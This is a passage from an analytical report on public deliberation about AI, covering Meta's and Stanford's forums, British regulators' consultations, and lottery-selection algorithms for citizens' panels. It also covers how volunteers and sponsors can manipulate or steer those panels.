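Even a perfect control group can show only that an event changed people's minds, not whether its briefing was fair, because a slanted event would change them too. In all ten national samples that the Stanford lab tabulated from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, more participants thought that AI had a positive effect on their lives after the event than before. The rise was 1 point in South Africa and almost 12 in Turkey, though these figures do not subtract the control groups' changes. Members of the Swiss assembly also left with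 a more favourable view. Participants may simply have learned about good uses of AI, but a company that sells AI benefits from this change whatever they recommend. The 2023 forum also increased the share of participants who had used a chatbot by 7 to 12 points, depending on the country.

Organisers could test for slant by giving half of the groups, chosen at random, a briefing written by the industry's critics. If both halves ended with similar opinions, it would matter much less who wrote the briefing.

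### What the companies changed

Meta has published the fullest account of what it did with the results. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with guiding features that tell users about AI and their data, informing Meta's policy on what chatbots remember, and helping a team choose a more neutral default for its agents. The most specific example comes from an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds. Meta says this forum played a direct role in adding "mute assist", a speech detection tool, to the features that creators of those worlds can use.

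These claims are hard to check because Meta might have added notifications and memory controls anyway. A proper comparison would need Meta's plans from before the forum, which nobody outside the company has published.

The policy on memory can at least be compared with what participants wanted. Meta reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. Participants had rated three versions of the idea, and these were their averages after deliberation:

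| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 4.02 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.15 |
| If the user is informed | 7.76 | 7.10 | 7.67 | 6.96 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 8.27 | 7.84 | 8.15 | 7.50 |

An average of about 7 out of 10 is solid support, but "overwhelming" overstates it. The version with a right to see and delete the history scored higher in all four countries. Deliberation also made more difference to its ratings, with a significant effect in Brazil, Spain and the United States, compared with only Spain for the version Meta quoted. Meta summarised the public's view with the less demanding of these two popular versions. It mentions that participants wanted user controls but leaves out deletion.

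The Industry-Wide Forum has had even less visible effect. Meta's page about it, updated in March 2026, lists findings but no product changes. In the Stanford lab's article, Joelle Pineau of Cohere said that participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". That may well be true, but a company has no reason to change anything if participants confirm its existing priorities. The article quotes no one from PayPal, the company with the most at stake in the findings on payments. PayPal could show that the forum mattered by publishing the largest payment an agent can make without approval, alongside the limit it had planned before the forum.

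After the 2024 forum, which involved 887 people in five countries, Meta promised to disclose more about its use of the results. It also agreed to support independent researchers evaluating the data, and the Stanford lab was to call past participants to tell them how Meta had responded, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Those calls could be a check on Meta, since participants know what they asked for, but they would work better if participants could publish a reply.

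### Who set the agenda and checked the briefing

Meta chooses the subjects of its own forums, looking for topics that are significant, difficult and broad, meaning that they affect a whole area of policy and "not just a single product". This is sensible for a method that takes so much effort, but it rules out asking whether Meta should launch a particular product. Meta also chose the four countries for 2023, all of which had many Meta users.

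Meta develops the briefing with the Stanford lab and outside experts, and an advisory committee vets it. In 2023 the committee also provided many of the expert speakers. Participants rated proposals that the organisers had written. They could argue for other ideas in their groups but could not add them to the questionnaire, whereas the Finnish assembly could ask for energy storage even though nobody had offered it.

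The Collective Intelligence Project, the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions reviewed the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing for balance. Some of them also spoke as experts. They are credible reviewers with no obvious wish to please PayPal. But the Collective Intelligence Project had also joined the lab as a partner and supplied survey findings, so it was reviewing an event it had helped to shape. Any bias would probably not favour the companies, because the Project publicly argues that AI laboratories should not be the only ones to decide how agents develop.

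The lab's article does not state who paid for the forum, who wrote the questions or who had the final word when reviewers and companies disagreed. Control over the final word was the problem in the British nuclear consultation of 2007, when outsiders commented on drafts that the ministry controlled. The Stanford lab's reputation makes the same problem less likely here, but outsiders could check if the drafts and comments were published.

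Software gives a sponsor new ways to influence a panel. Participants in the glasses forum could question a chatbot before the event, and 56.5% of them did. It answered only from the briefing material, which prevented it from inventing arguments but also from raising anything the briefing had left out. Meta's AI experts have also begun research with the lab on using AI to summarise the themes of discussions as they happen, and to support exchanges between participants and experts. A company should not supply or tune the tool that summarises what people think of its products, even if it does so honestly, because participants could not tell whether a criticism had been lost.

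The Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, ran a citizens' jury on AI decisions with the AI company DeepMind as a partner. A charity can protect a jury's independence if it controls the question and can publish results that its partner dislikes. If it depends on the partner for money or experts, its name may only lend credibility to the partner's agenda. The written agreement between them would therefore be a better guide to the jury's independence than the name on the report.

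Other AI companies have tried similar projects. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examined those commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. One advocate of the method, who had watched Meta's process from the inside, described it in an article reposted by The Living Library. He considered it a valuable proof of concept, but thought it would have to be more open and give participants more power before it could be called truly democratic. He also disclosed that he was advising OpenAI on a similar project.

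The purpose of consultation can also narrow. In July 2026 the Stanford lab held an invitation-only symposium for industry leaders and experts. The theme in its *Understanding AI Adoption* was what makes people trust and adopt AI and what stops them. Companies have good reasons to ask this, but asking it this way means treating a customer's reluctance to give an AI agent access to her savings as an obstacle to explain, even though she may be right.

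### What British regulators ask, and whom

The Bank of England, which is responsible for the stability of Britain's financial system, has met members of the public through its Citizens' Forum since 2018. Johnny Runge of King's College London reviewed the resulting Citizens' Panels by attending events, interviewing staff and participants, and reading notes from earlier meetings. The Bank's *Citizens' Panels programme*, updated in November 2025, reports his findings. Participants said they trusted the Bank more and understood it better, but Runge found it was not always easy to see how their feedback affected policy.

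People may be right to trust the Bank more even without seeing that they have influenced it, since meeting officials can show them that the officials are competent. But a regulator could increase trust in this way without changing any decisions, so Runge's most important recommendations are to tell people how the Bank uses their feedback and what has changed as a result. The Bank says that its summaries now show what has changed, and that more of its teams take part. It has also introduced written question cards, which help people who dislike speaking in front of officials.

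The Bank finds panel members partly through colleges, food banks, housing groups, libraries and doctors' surgeries, and does not select them by lottery. This probably reaches some residents whom a postal invitation would miss, but the panels' views can't be used to estimate what the whole population thinks. The Bank's summary of the review does not mention AI.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, launched a separate body for AI, the AI Consortium, on 2 May 2025. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium*, it is for "public-private engagement" and gathers input from stakeholders. Its members discuss new uses of AI and the risks to firms and the wider financial system, and their advice informs how the two regulators respond. The Bank's description mentions firms but not consumers or residents.

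So residents in the Citizens' Panels have no stated role on AI, and the Consortium, which advises on AI, has no stated place for residents. The Consortium understandably needs people who know how banks use these systems, but this division also means that firms can tell regulators which safeguards are too expensive without anyone present who has had an account frozen. Canada's consumer protection agency went a little further in November 2025, when it invited consumer organisations to a workshop of more than 55 experts on AI in finance, according to the Global Risk Institute's *FIFAI II*. Consumer organisations know the complaints well, but their representatives are professionals speaking for other people.

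The Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 5,026 consumers for a review of AI, ten times as many people as took part in the Industry-Wide Forum. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The survey can measure how many people use AI for financial decisions or distrust it, but not what they would think after learning that a stricter fraud check also blocks more legitimate payments. The regulator has to make choices that involve this kind of trade-off.

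### Why a payment failure is harder to discuss than a refused loan

A panel can discuss a refused loan much as the British jurors discussed a rejected job application. A witness can describe what happened, an expert can list the factors the software used, and everyone can imagine being the applicant. Harm to the financial system as a whole is different because it can arise even when every individual decision looks acceptable.

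The forum's main safeguard, the user's approval, may not prevent a bank run. In an invented example, a bank can pay out £1 billion in one day. A popular AI agent finds that a rival offers half a percentage point more interest, and on the same morning it suggests to 500,000 of the bank's customers that they move their £5,000 savings. Each would gain £25 a year. If 300,000 approve, the bank must find £1.5 billion by evening, and it runs out of cash even though every customer understood the proposal and made a sensible choice. A panel that considered only its members' own accounts would probably have endorsed the agent.

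Shared software creates a similar problem. In a hypothetical example, ten banks of equal size each have an AI system that screens payments for fraud and wrongly blocks every payment on one day in 1,000. The banks use either ten different systems, whose failures are unrelated, or the same one.

| | Ten different systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| A particular customer's bank fails | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
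| Three or more banks fail on the same day | About once in 23,000 years | About once in 2.7 years |

The first figure in the bottom row is the number of ways to choose three banks out of ten, 120, multiplied by the chance that three particular banks fail together, (1/1,000)³. The result is about one day in 8 million.

Whether banks used different AI systems or shared one, a customer would notice no difference on an ordinary bad day, and tests of each bank's software would give identical results. But if the systems are different, someone whose card fails can use another card or borrow from a neighbour. If the banks share one system, the neighbour's card fails too, and so do the supermarket's payments to its suppliers. Real banks would fall between these extremes, because even different systems may learn from similar data.

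Lay panels also face practical obstacles here. The jurors in Brussels could picture a household without heating, but few people have lived through a failure of all payments, so there may be no witness to invite. A regulator may also refuse to tell a panel which banks depend on which supplier, because the list would be useful to an attacker. No single company is responsible for the combined risk of many firms using the same software. PayPal can ask its customers how they want its agent to behave, but it has little reason to ask them about that risk.

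A regulator is therefore the natural sponsor, and it could leave estimating the probabilities to specialists. The Consortium's members could prepare two or three simulated failures, provided someone independent of the firms checked the assumptions. Residents could then discuss how long people can manage without payments, whether wages and benefits should go through before other transfers, and how much a backup is worth. Suppose that, in the example above, a second system from another supplier would prevent the shared failures and cost each customer £4 a year, or about £11 for each day of failure avoided. Someone with a salary, savings and three cards might consider this poor value, while someone who is paid and shops daily might gladly pay it.

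## How members are chosen by lot, and how the lottery can be manipulated

A regulator that wanted residents to discuss payment failures would first have to choose which residents to include. Most organisers of lay panels use a lottery, but few people will give up several weekends, so organisers have to correct for who volunteers. That correction gives volunteers a reason to lie about themselves. Most research on this uses records of real panels whose topics the organisers kept private, so the findings concern lotteries in general, not panels on AI.

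### Invitation, then selection

Organisers invite thousands of residents at random. Those who accept form a pool and report traits such as their age, sex, education and sometimes their opinions. Software then draws the panel from the pool, subject to quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

Usually only 2% to 5% of the people invited accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). The Swiss assembly on AI and the Finnish assembly on household energy were both at the low end.

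A low acceptance rate does harm mainly because some people are more likely to accept than others. Graduates, for example, accept more often than other people. Suppose that a third of residents have degrees, and that 6% of graduates and 2% of everyone else accept. Out of 9,000 invitations, 3,000 go to graduates, of whom 180 accept, and 6,000 go to other people, of whom 120 accept. The pool is then 60% graduates. Sending more invitations would enlarge the pool without reducing the share of graduates.

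The subject of the panel also affects who volunteers. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, based on a real panel, in which 96 of 100 volunteers for a climate panel are more concerned about climate change, compared with 80% of the population. A panel on AI in the power grid would probably attract too many software engineers and too many people who already distrust AI.

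In some countries, organisers can also invite people from only a limited number of towns. In Germany, this is because municipalities hold residents' addresses. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, develops ways to choose the towns that still give every resident the same chance of an invitation. Even with equal chances, a small town can be left out. If 20,000 letters go to a country of 80 million, a town of 5,000 would receive 1.25 letters on average. If organisers send letters in batches of 50 per town, that town has a 2.5% chance of receiving a batch and otherwise gets none. If the town is next to a power station, the draw will usually leave out the station's neighbours.

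### Seventy men and thirty women

Suppose that 70 men and 30 women volunteer for a panel of 20. A simple lottery would give each of them a 20% chance and would produce, on average, a panel of 14 men and six women. If the quotas require ten of each, the chances become

*man: 10/70 = 14%*  
*woman: 10/30 = 33%*

A woman in the pool is now more than twice as likely as a man to get a seat. Whether this is unfair depends on when one measures the chance. If the organisers wrote to 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the average man and the average woman who received a letter each had a 10 in 2,000 chance of a seat. The quota equalises these chances by giving women in the pool better odds than men. A man who wanted to take part could still object that his odds were worse than those of a woman in the same pool.

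With one quota, organisers can hold two separate draws. Real panels have quotas for four to eight traits, and a volunteer who helps fill one quota may overfill another. Even finding a panel that meets every quota can be hard.

### Raising the lowest chance

Older selection software filled the seats one by one, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being on it. Flanigan, Gölz, Gupta, Hennig and Procaccia designed a method, called Leximin, that makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as the quotas allow. It works in five steps:

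1. The software finds a few panels that satisfy every quota.
2. It assigns each of these panels a probability, choosing the probabilities that make the unluckiest volunteer's chance as high as possible.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would improve the result most, and adds it to the list.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no new panel would help. It then raises the second-lowest chance in the same way, then the third-lowest, and so on.
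5. It draws one panel from the list, using the final probabilities.

The third step relies on a search because there are too many possible panels to list. Even the small example above allows about 10 billion billion combinations of ten men and ten women. The designers proved that a short list of panels is always enough to reach the best result, because fairness here depends only on each person's chance of being selected, not on who sits with whom.

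They compared Leximin with the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had been using. The comparison covered ten real panels from six organisations in Europe and North America. These are five of them:

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, old method | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |
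| 250 | 20 | 8.0% | At most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | At most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |

The old method gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, mainly people with several traits that were common in the pool. In the median panel, the unluckiest volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. Such people's greater willingness to volunteer could not make up for this, because they would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as everyone else, which is impossible when the average rate is 2% or more. In the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the old method than Leximin gave to anyone.

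By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin for more than 40 panels. The method lets outsiders check the draw. For a panel in Michigan, organisers used it to produce a numbered list of 1,000 possible panels, then drew three digits live from lottery machines to choose one. Each volunteer could look up how many of the listed panels included them. An organiser who wanted to keep out an awkward volunteer would have had to do so before publishing the list, and the volunteer could have noticed.

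### What a volunteer gains by lying

Quotas depend on what volunteers report about themselves. In the climate example, the panel has ten seats, two of them reserved for people who are less concerned about climate change. Only four such people volunteer. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has an 8% chance of being selected. If he claims to be less concerned, he competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance.

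His lie also lowers the chance of selection for each of the four honest volunteers in the smaller group from 50% to 40%. If he is selected, the people he pretended to represent lose half their seats. The lie is easy to plan because anyone can guess which kind of person seldom volunteers for a climate panel.

Organisers have told researchers that people who misreport usually act alone and claim to belong to a marginalised group that is short of volunteers. These people tend to choose traits that are hard to check, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024). This evidence is anecdotal and would miss anyone who lied successfully. Opinions are the hardest trait to check, which weakens quotas like South Korea's for members' prior views on the reactors. Organisers could reduce the risk by asking for opinions in a general survey before they mention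 a panel.

Random invitation protects against organised groups better than advertising for volunteers does. If organisers send 20,000 letters at random in a city of a million adults, about ten will reach the 500 loyal supporters of a campaign or company. If all ten accept, along with 3% of everyone else invited, they make up ten of about 610 volunteers. When organisers advertise for volunteers instead, as they did in Brussels, all 500 can apply.

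### Selection rules that resist lying

Leximin is especially easy to manipulate. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues proved that in some pools one volunteer can guarantee her own selection by lying, however many people volunteer. Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, so a volunteer who seems to make room for many people with low chances can end up on every panel.

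Quotas can leave some volunteers with no chance of selection, as in this invented example adapted from Baharav and Flanigan. A panel of 20 must have ten men and ten women, and also ten graduates and ten people without degrees. The 800 volunteers are 201 women with degrees, 200 men without degrees and 399 men with degrees. A male graduate could join only if a woman without a degree balanced him, and no such woman volunteered. Every valid panel therefore consists of ten female graduates and ten men without degrees, so the 399 male graduates have no chance of selection, while each woman has a chance of about 5%.

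One of the women now claims that she has no degree. The software can pair her with any one of the 399 men, so her presence gives all of them a chance. How much she gains depends on the selection rule:

| Rule | Liar's chance | Each male graduate's chance | Liar's chance if the pool were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin: raise the lowest chance | 100% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Goldilocks: limit both extremes | 50% | 0.13% | 16% |
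| Maximum entropy: every valid panel equally likely | 52% | 0.13% | 9% |
| Minimax: lower the highest chance | 5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Minimax removes the incentive to lie, but it can leave a volunteer with no chance of selection. This happened to at least one volunteer in eight of the nine real panels that Baharav and Flanigan examined, even though the quotas would have allowed everyone some chance.

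They designed Goldilocks as a compromise. It looks for the lottery with the lowest total of

*(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance)*

so a very high chance and a very low one both count against a lottery. On seven of the nine panels, its highest and lowest chances were both within 10% of the best possible. On the other two, the unluckiest volunteer had 28% and 30% less chance than under the fairest rule. In return, the luckiest volunteer's chance was 1.1 and 1.4 times the minimum possible, compared with 2 and 3.5 times under Leximin. This seems a modest price. On four panels, though, the quotas themselves made someone's selection certain, and no rule could change that.

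Maximum entropy is the easiest to explain to the public. In effect, the organisers draw 20 names at random, discard them if they break a quota, and repeat until a draw succeeds. This would take far too long in practice, so *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents software that produces the same odds. The software worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries, failing only on some that had at least eight traits with quotas. The paper also proves that maximum entropy resists lying as well as any rule can, under certain assumptions about the pool. The drawback is again unfairness to the unluckiest volunteers, whose chance of selection averaged 3.4% across 47 real lotteries, against 8.0% under Leximin and 7.7% under Goldilocks.

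A larger pool helps with every rule in the table except Leximin, but it is expensive. At an acceptance rate of 2% to 5%, a pool of 8,000 would take between 160,000 and 400,000 letters. Organisers can more cheaply set fewer quotas and choose traits they can check, such as age and address, but a panel without a quota for opinion may consist mostly of people on one side.

### Choosing alternates

Even a well-drawn panel can lose its balance when members drop out, as the Brussels jury did. Assos, Baharav and colleagues compared dropout rates in three American and 22 Canadian assemblies in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Illness, a cancelled babysitter or an extra shift at work can keep anyone away,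 but people with less money have fewer ways to solve these problems.

Some organisers prepare for dropouts by choosing a second panel and paying it to attend the first day. This is expensive, and the second panel has the same makeup as the first, although dropouts will not be spread evenly across groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that a panel of 20 has six members under 30, each with a 25% chance of dropping out, and 14 older members, each with a 5% chance. The organisers can afford four alternates. If they roughly match the panel's proportions, with one young alternate and three older ones, there is a 47% chance that they cannot replace every dropout with someone of the same age group. With three young alternates and one older one, the chance falls to 18%.

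The 2025 method does this for many traits at once. It estimates each member's risk of dropping out from records of earlier assemblies, simulates 300 sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average.

The researchers tested the method on the three American assemblies. When they assumed the estimated risks were correct, it needed only half as many alternates as panel members to match the results of choosing replacements from the whole pool after seeing who was missing. But this simulation favoured the method, because it used the same risks to choose the alternates and to judge them.

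The results were less clear when the researchers used real dropouts. The full method did best in one assembly. A simpler version that gave everyone the same dropout risk did better in the other two, though only one person had dropped out of one of these. The estimates of that risk came from only two other assemblies each time, and they were poor in both cases where the simpler version won. An organiser without good records should probably use the simpler version, which still beat the usual approach of copying the quotas.

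Both versions choose alternates without any random draw, which weakens the lottery. A volunteer whose traits made her an ideal replacement could be certain of a place on the reserve list, and someone could exploit this by lying about their traits. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, developed a method that chooses a slightly larger panel instead of alternates and lets organisers limit how high or low anyone's chance of selection may be. It also allows for dropouts that happen together, for example because of a snowstorm. Each tightening of the limits made the final panel match its quotas less well, by a roughly constant amount.

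### Extra seats for the people most exposed

A lottery that mirrors the population gives few seats to a small group, even if that group has the most to lose. Suppose one resident in 200 depends on electrical medical equipment at home, such as a ventilator, and could die in a power cut. A random panel of 20 deciding who loses power in a shortage would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

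The best reason for extra seats is that these members know things others do not, such as how long a backup battery really lasts. They can also correct a mistaken assumption in a small-group discussion, when a witness who spoke earlier is no longer present. A reserved seat shows the exposed group that its risk counts, which matters if it later has to accept the decision.

Reserving seats also has drawbacks. Two reserved seats out of 20 would give 0.5% of residents 10% of the votes. Under Snohomish County's 80% rule, any five of the 20 members could block a recommendation, so the two reserved members would need only three others to do so. Organisers would also have to decide who counts as exposed. People who live near a power station, people who cannot afford higher bills and small shops with freezers all have a claim, and the sponsor could choose among them to get the result it wants. Exposed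 people do not all agree either, as the dispute among the South Korean reactors' neighbours showed.

Reserved seats also give people a reason to lie. If three of 200 volunteers use medical equipment and compete for two reserved seats, a fourth person who falsely claims to use it has a 50% chance of selection instead of 9%. Organisers can easily check an address, but to check a medical condition they have to ask for private records.

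*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that decisions about personal data be made by assemblies that represent only the people affected and consent or refuse on behalf of the whole group. Nobody has tried this yet. It suits a service with a clear set of users better than a power grid, which affects everyone to different degrees.

For a decision on which homes lose power, a few extra seats for people who rely on medical equipment are worth the complications. These members should participate fully, and the report should give each vote with and without them so that readers can see whether they changed the result. If the utility keeps a register of customers who use medical equipment, an independent body could invite people from it at random. Asking a patients' association to nominate members would be simpler, but it would replace the lottery with the association's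 choice. Organisers would also have to let people join from home, since someone on a ventilator may be unable to spend three weekends in a conference centre.

The case for reserved seats is weaker for a general question, such as whether AI should forecast demand. People differ less in their exposure on such a question, and the members in those seats would mostly be voting on matters they know no more about than anyone else.

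### What 20 people can represent

Quotas can make a panel of 20 match the population on a few separate traits, to the nearest seat. Each seat represents 5% of residents, so a group that makes up 2% gets either no seat or more than its share.

Quotas for individual traits don't guarantee that a panel includes every combination of traits. A panel can meet its quotas for women and for people without degrees and still have no woman without a degree. One of the real panels of 20 had quotas for 20 categories across six traits. Those categories can combine in at least 320 ways, so at least 300 combinations had to be missing from the panel.

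Chance determines how well a panel represents traits without a quota, but the odds depend on the selection software. De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quota for one trait at a time from real lotteries and checked how often the resulting panels would have met it anyway. For many traits, panels chosen by Leximin and Goldilocks never did, because these methods draw from a short list of panels and none on the list happened to fit. Drawing from all valid panels avoided this problem. A version of Leximin that kept each person's chance of selection but spread it over as many panels as possible also did much better, though it was slow and finished for only 48 of the 86 lotteries. Organisers who expect a trait without a quota to matter, such as whether members heat their homes with electricity, have good reason to use one of these newer methods.

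Twenty people are also too few to measure public opinion, because the sampling error alone is about 22 percentage points either way. Quotas for age or education do not solve this, because the one young graduate on a panel does not hold the average opinion of young graduates and, unlike most of them, she volunteered.

A small panel is better for identifying issues than for measuring public support. If one resident in ten has a particular worry about a plan for power cuts, a random panel of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one person with that worry. If only one in 100 has it, the chance is 18%. A utility could therefore use a panel of 20 to discover that its plan had overlooked people who live on the tenth floor and depend on a lift. It would need a much larger sample to estimate how many customers would accept longer cuts elsewhere to keep the lifts running.

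## How sponsors and interest groups can steer a panel

Even when a fair lottery selects a panel's members, sponsors, organisers and outside groups can influence what the members discuss, what they hear and what becomes of their conclusions. Most evidence of this steering comes from panels on older technologies, so applying it to AI in infrastructure is an inference.

### Eight points of control

A sponsor decides whether and when to convene a panel. It can pick a moment that suits it, as critics accused President Moon of doing when he wanted a way out of his pledge on the two reactors, or avoid a subject for years by never convening one. *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?* looked for political patterns in European lay panels, which academics call mini-publics. The study found patchy links between governing parties and early decisions to commission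 a panel, but robust evidence of an ideological pattern in how governments designed them.

The sponsor writes the remit and can leave out any decision it wants to make itself, as the Brussels researchers did when they discouraged jurors from asking whether AI should share out electricity at all. The budget determines how many days the panel meets and who organises it. Hendriks and Carson's *Can the market help the forum?* describes a growing market in which firms sell the design, facilitation and evaluation of panels to governments and advocacy groups. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to spare its client embarrassment, even if the client never asks it to. The successor to the Danish Board of Technology has depended on paying clients since parliament ended the Board's grant.

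Briefing material shapes what members take to be established fact, and in 2007 the British ministry had final say over it. Witnesses have a similar influence, and the Swiss assembly on AI heard first from an expert at the institution that organised it. Facilitators decide when to end discussion of a topic, and in Snohomish County they cut off one about data centres' effects on the environment. Steering by facilitators is the hardest to prove, because giving a critic two minutes and a supporter four leaves nothing that a complainant could quote.

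After a panel finishes, someone summarises its conclusions for people who were not there. Meta's summary quoted the less demanding of two popular proposals on what chatbots may remember. Decision-makers then choose which recommendations to follow. The Texas legislature, for example, adopted customers' views on renewable power but not their doubts about competition.

Small influences can add up. Suppose 43% of members would support a plan without steering, and the remit, organiser, briefing, witnesses and facilitators each add three percentage points. Support then reaches 58%, although an inspector examining any one of the five would find little to object to.

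### Bagg's case for narrow questions

The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), argues that people chosen by lot are more useful as a check on elites than as lawmakers. In his account, wealthy interests can capture officials by influencing who gets elected or appointed and by offering them well-paid jobs later, and a shared outlook often helps. These influences largely don't reach people picked by lottery to serve for a few days.

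That advantage shrinks when the task is open-ended. Lawmakers have to weigh many policies against one another, and Bagg thinks even gifted people would need years of training to do so independently. Whoever trains them gains the influence that the lottery was supposed to remove. He compares this with "information capture", in which regulators who depend on an industry for their facts end up favouring it by default.

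He therefore proposes "citizen oversight juries". Service would be compulsory, to avoid relying on volunteers, and would last a few days or weeks. Opposing advocates would argue a yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a private interest over a defined public one, and the standard of proof would be fixed in advance. An appeal or a contract above a certain value could trigger a jury. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or send it for further review.

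A jury of this kind would suit some decisions about AI in infrastructure. If a consumer group alleged that a regulator had ignored a failed trial when approving a utility's dispatch software, jurors could hear both sides and decide. They could also judge, largely from an operator's records, whether it had kept to limits set before a power shortage.

The proposal is untested, and Bagg accepts that its feasibility is an open question. A supplier could also pay for far better advocates than a consumer group could. The larger gap is that someone must first write the standard. A jury cannot rule on whether an operator treated districts fairly until a law or an earlier panel has defined fairness. Setting the penalty for cutting off a district also requires someone to set a standard, though this is much narrower than lawmaking because members would choose among a few values.

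Bagg prefers yes-or-no questions, while DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) warns against them and tells sponsors to share a dilemma instead of selling a solution. The two pieces of advice fit different tasks. A panel asked "Should we buy this system?" has only the sponsor's plan to consider, whereas a panel asked "Did the operator break this rule?" judges the operator against a standard the operator did not write.

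### Why interest groups join, boycott or attack panels

In late 2000 the environment minister of New South Wales, Australia, commissioned a review of whether buyers should pay a refundable deposit on drinks containers. Environmental groups and local councils wanted the deposit, and the drinks and packaging industries opposed it. The review included a citizens' jury. Hendriks (2002), who managed the review's social research, describes the jury in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups*.

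The organisers met the interest groups four times to prepare the background documents. The groups were enthusiastic at first, but resistance grew, and by the fourth meeting industry groups were attacking the competence of the organisers and of the outside committee that checked their work. The industry groups also lobbied the premier and the minister, who stood by the review, and then withdrew a week before the jury met. To keep the evidence balanced, the organisers barred the groups that were still willing to speak. Officials and academics presented the arguments instead, and jurors were frustrated that they could not question the groups directly.

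Hendriks attributes the hostility to what such groups lose. A panel brings in people who represent no organisation, makes the groups witnesses rather than negotiators, and moves the argument from private meetings into the open. Groups on both sides asked her why anyone would consult people with no knowledge of the issue or interest in it. Her later *When the forum meets interest politics* compares four cases, in which groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruption. Groups were most likely to support a panel when the political context gave them something to gain from it.

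A software supplier that already meets the regulator every month has little reason to welcome a panel, while a campaign group that cannot get a meeting has good reason to welcome one. Access is not the only factor, though. The environmental groups that left the British nuclear consultation had less access than the industry, but they left because they believed ministers had already decided.

The New South Wales organisers' rule on balance also rewarded the walkout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier expects a 30% chance of persuading a panel that hears both sides, 50% if the panel hears neither, and 10% if it hears only the critics. Under that rule, the panel hears neither side if the supplier withdraws, so withdrawing raises its chances from 30% to 50%. If the organisers let the critics speak anyway, withdrawing cuts its chances to 10%. Organisers could keep the hearing fair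 by asking an independent expert to present the absent side's published arguments and by telling members why the seat is empty.

### Participation-washing

Participation-washing is the use of a panel to approve a decision the sponsor has already made. The sponsor can do this without influencing the members. For example, a utility that has signed a ten-year contract for control-room software could run a fair panel on how to explain the software to customers, then announce that residents had "helped shape" its AI programme.

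The label "strategic use" is easy to apply too broadly. Marx's *Institutionalizing Deliberative Mini-Publics and the Politics of Strategic Use* treats it as a spectrum, from routine choices about when to commission a panel and how much to spend on it to selective information and the cherry-picking of recommendations. A useful test is to ask the sponsor, before the panel meets, what it would do after each possible answer. If it would do the same thing whatever members decided, it is paying for publicity. South Korean President Moon Jae-in passed this test because he had promised to follow the result of the 2017 panel on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors.

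Officials sometimes ask the public an open question with no means of using the replies. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared calls for public comment on AI policy in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, more than half of them from academics. None of the governments advertised widely, and the study found little sign that officials responded to the comments. These were open calls rather than panels, and poor follow-up does not prove bad faith, but a government can still cite such an exercise as proof that it consulted.

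### What the evidence supports among safeguards

The evidence on safeguards comes mostly from single cases. Few researchers have compared similar panels with and without a given safeguard, so nobody can quantify how much any of them helps.

Advisory groups with members from a range of perspectives often oversee British assemblies, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. An oversight group's powers seem to matter more than its balance, as the contrast between Texas and Britain showed. In Ireland, a chair and a secretary run each national assembly. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* credits them with negotiating a better selection process and payment for members, and with adding an advisory group of people with direct experience of the subject. Critics reply that politicians still control the agenda and that chairs influence the outcome. Insiders with some standing can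 apparently improve procedures more easily than they can change the question an assembly is asked.

South Korea's book, with a chapter from each side, is the best example of briefing material written by opposing sides. It kept the sponsor out of the text but left some claims unchecked. The format also allows for only two positions. An operator might use AI just to forecast demand, to advise staff, or to act without them, and a book with one chapter for AI and one against could leave out the option of using it to advise staff.

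Letting panel members choose witnesses guards against steering only if they have time to look for some. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, gives members more formal control than the Danish conferences did. Since 2019, a council of 24 former panel members, drawn by lot, has formally chosen the experts for each new panel. But the council has always accepted the list that parliament's officials prepare, because it meets only once a month and has a heavy workload. A panel could use this right better if it had a small budget and its own researcher, who could find two or three people the organisers had not thought of.

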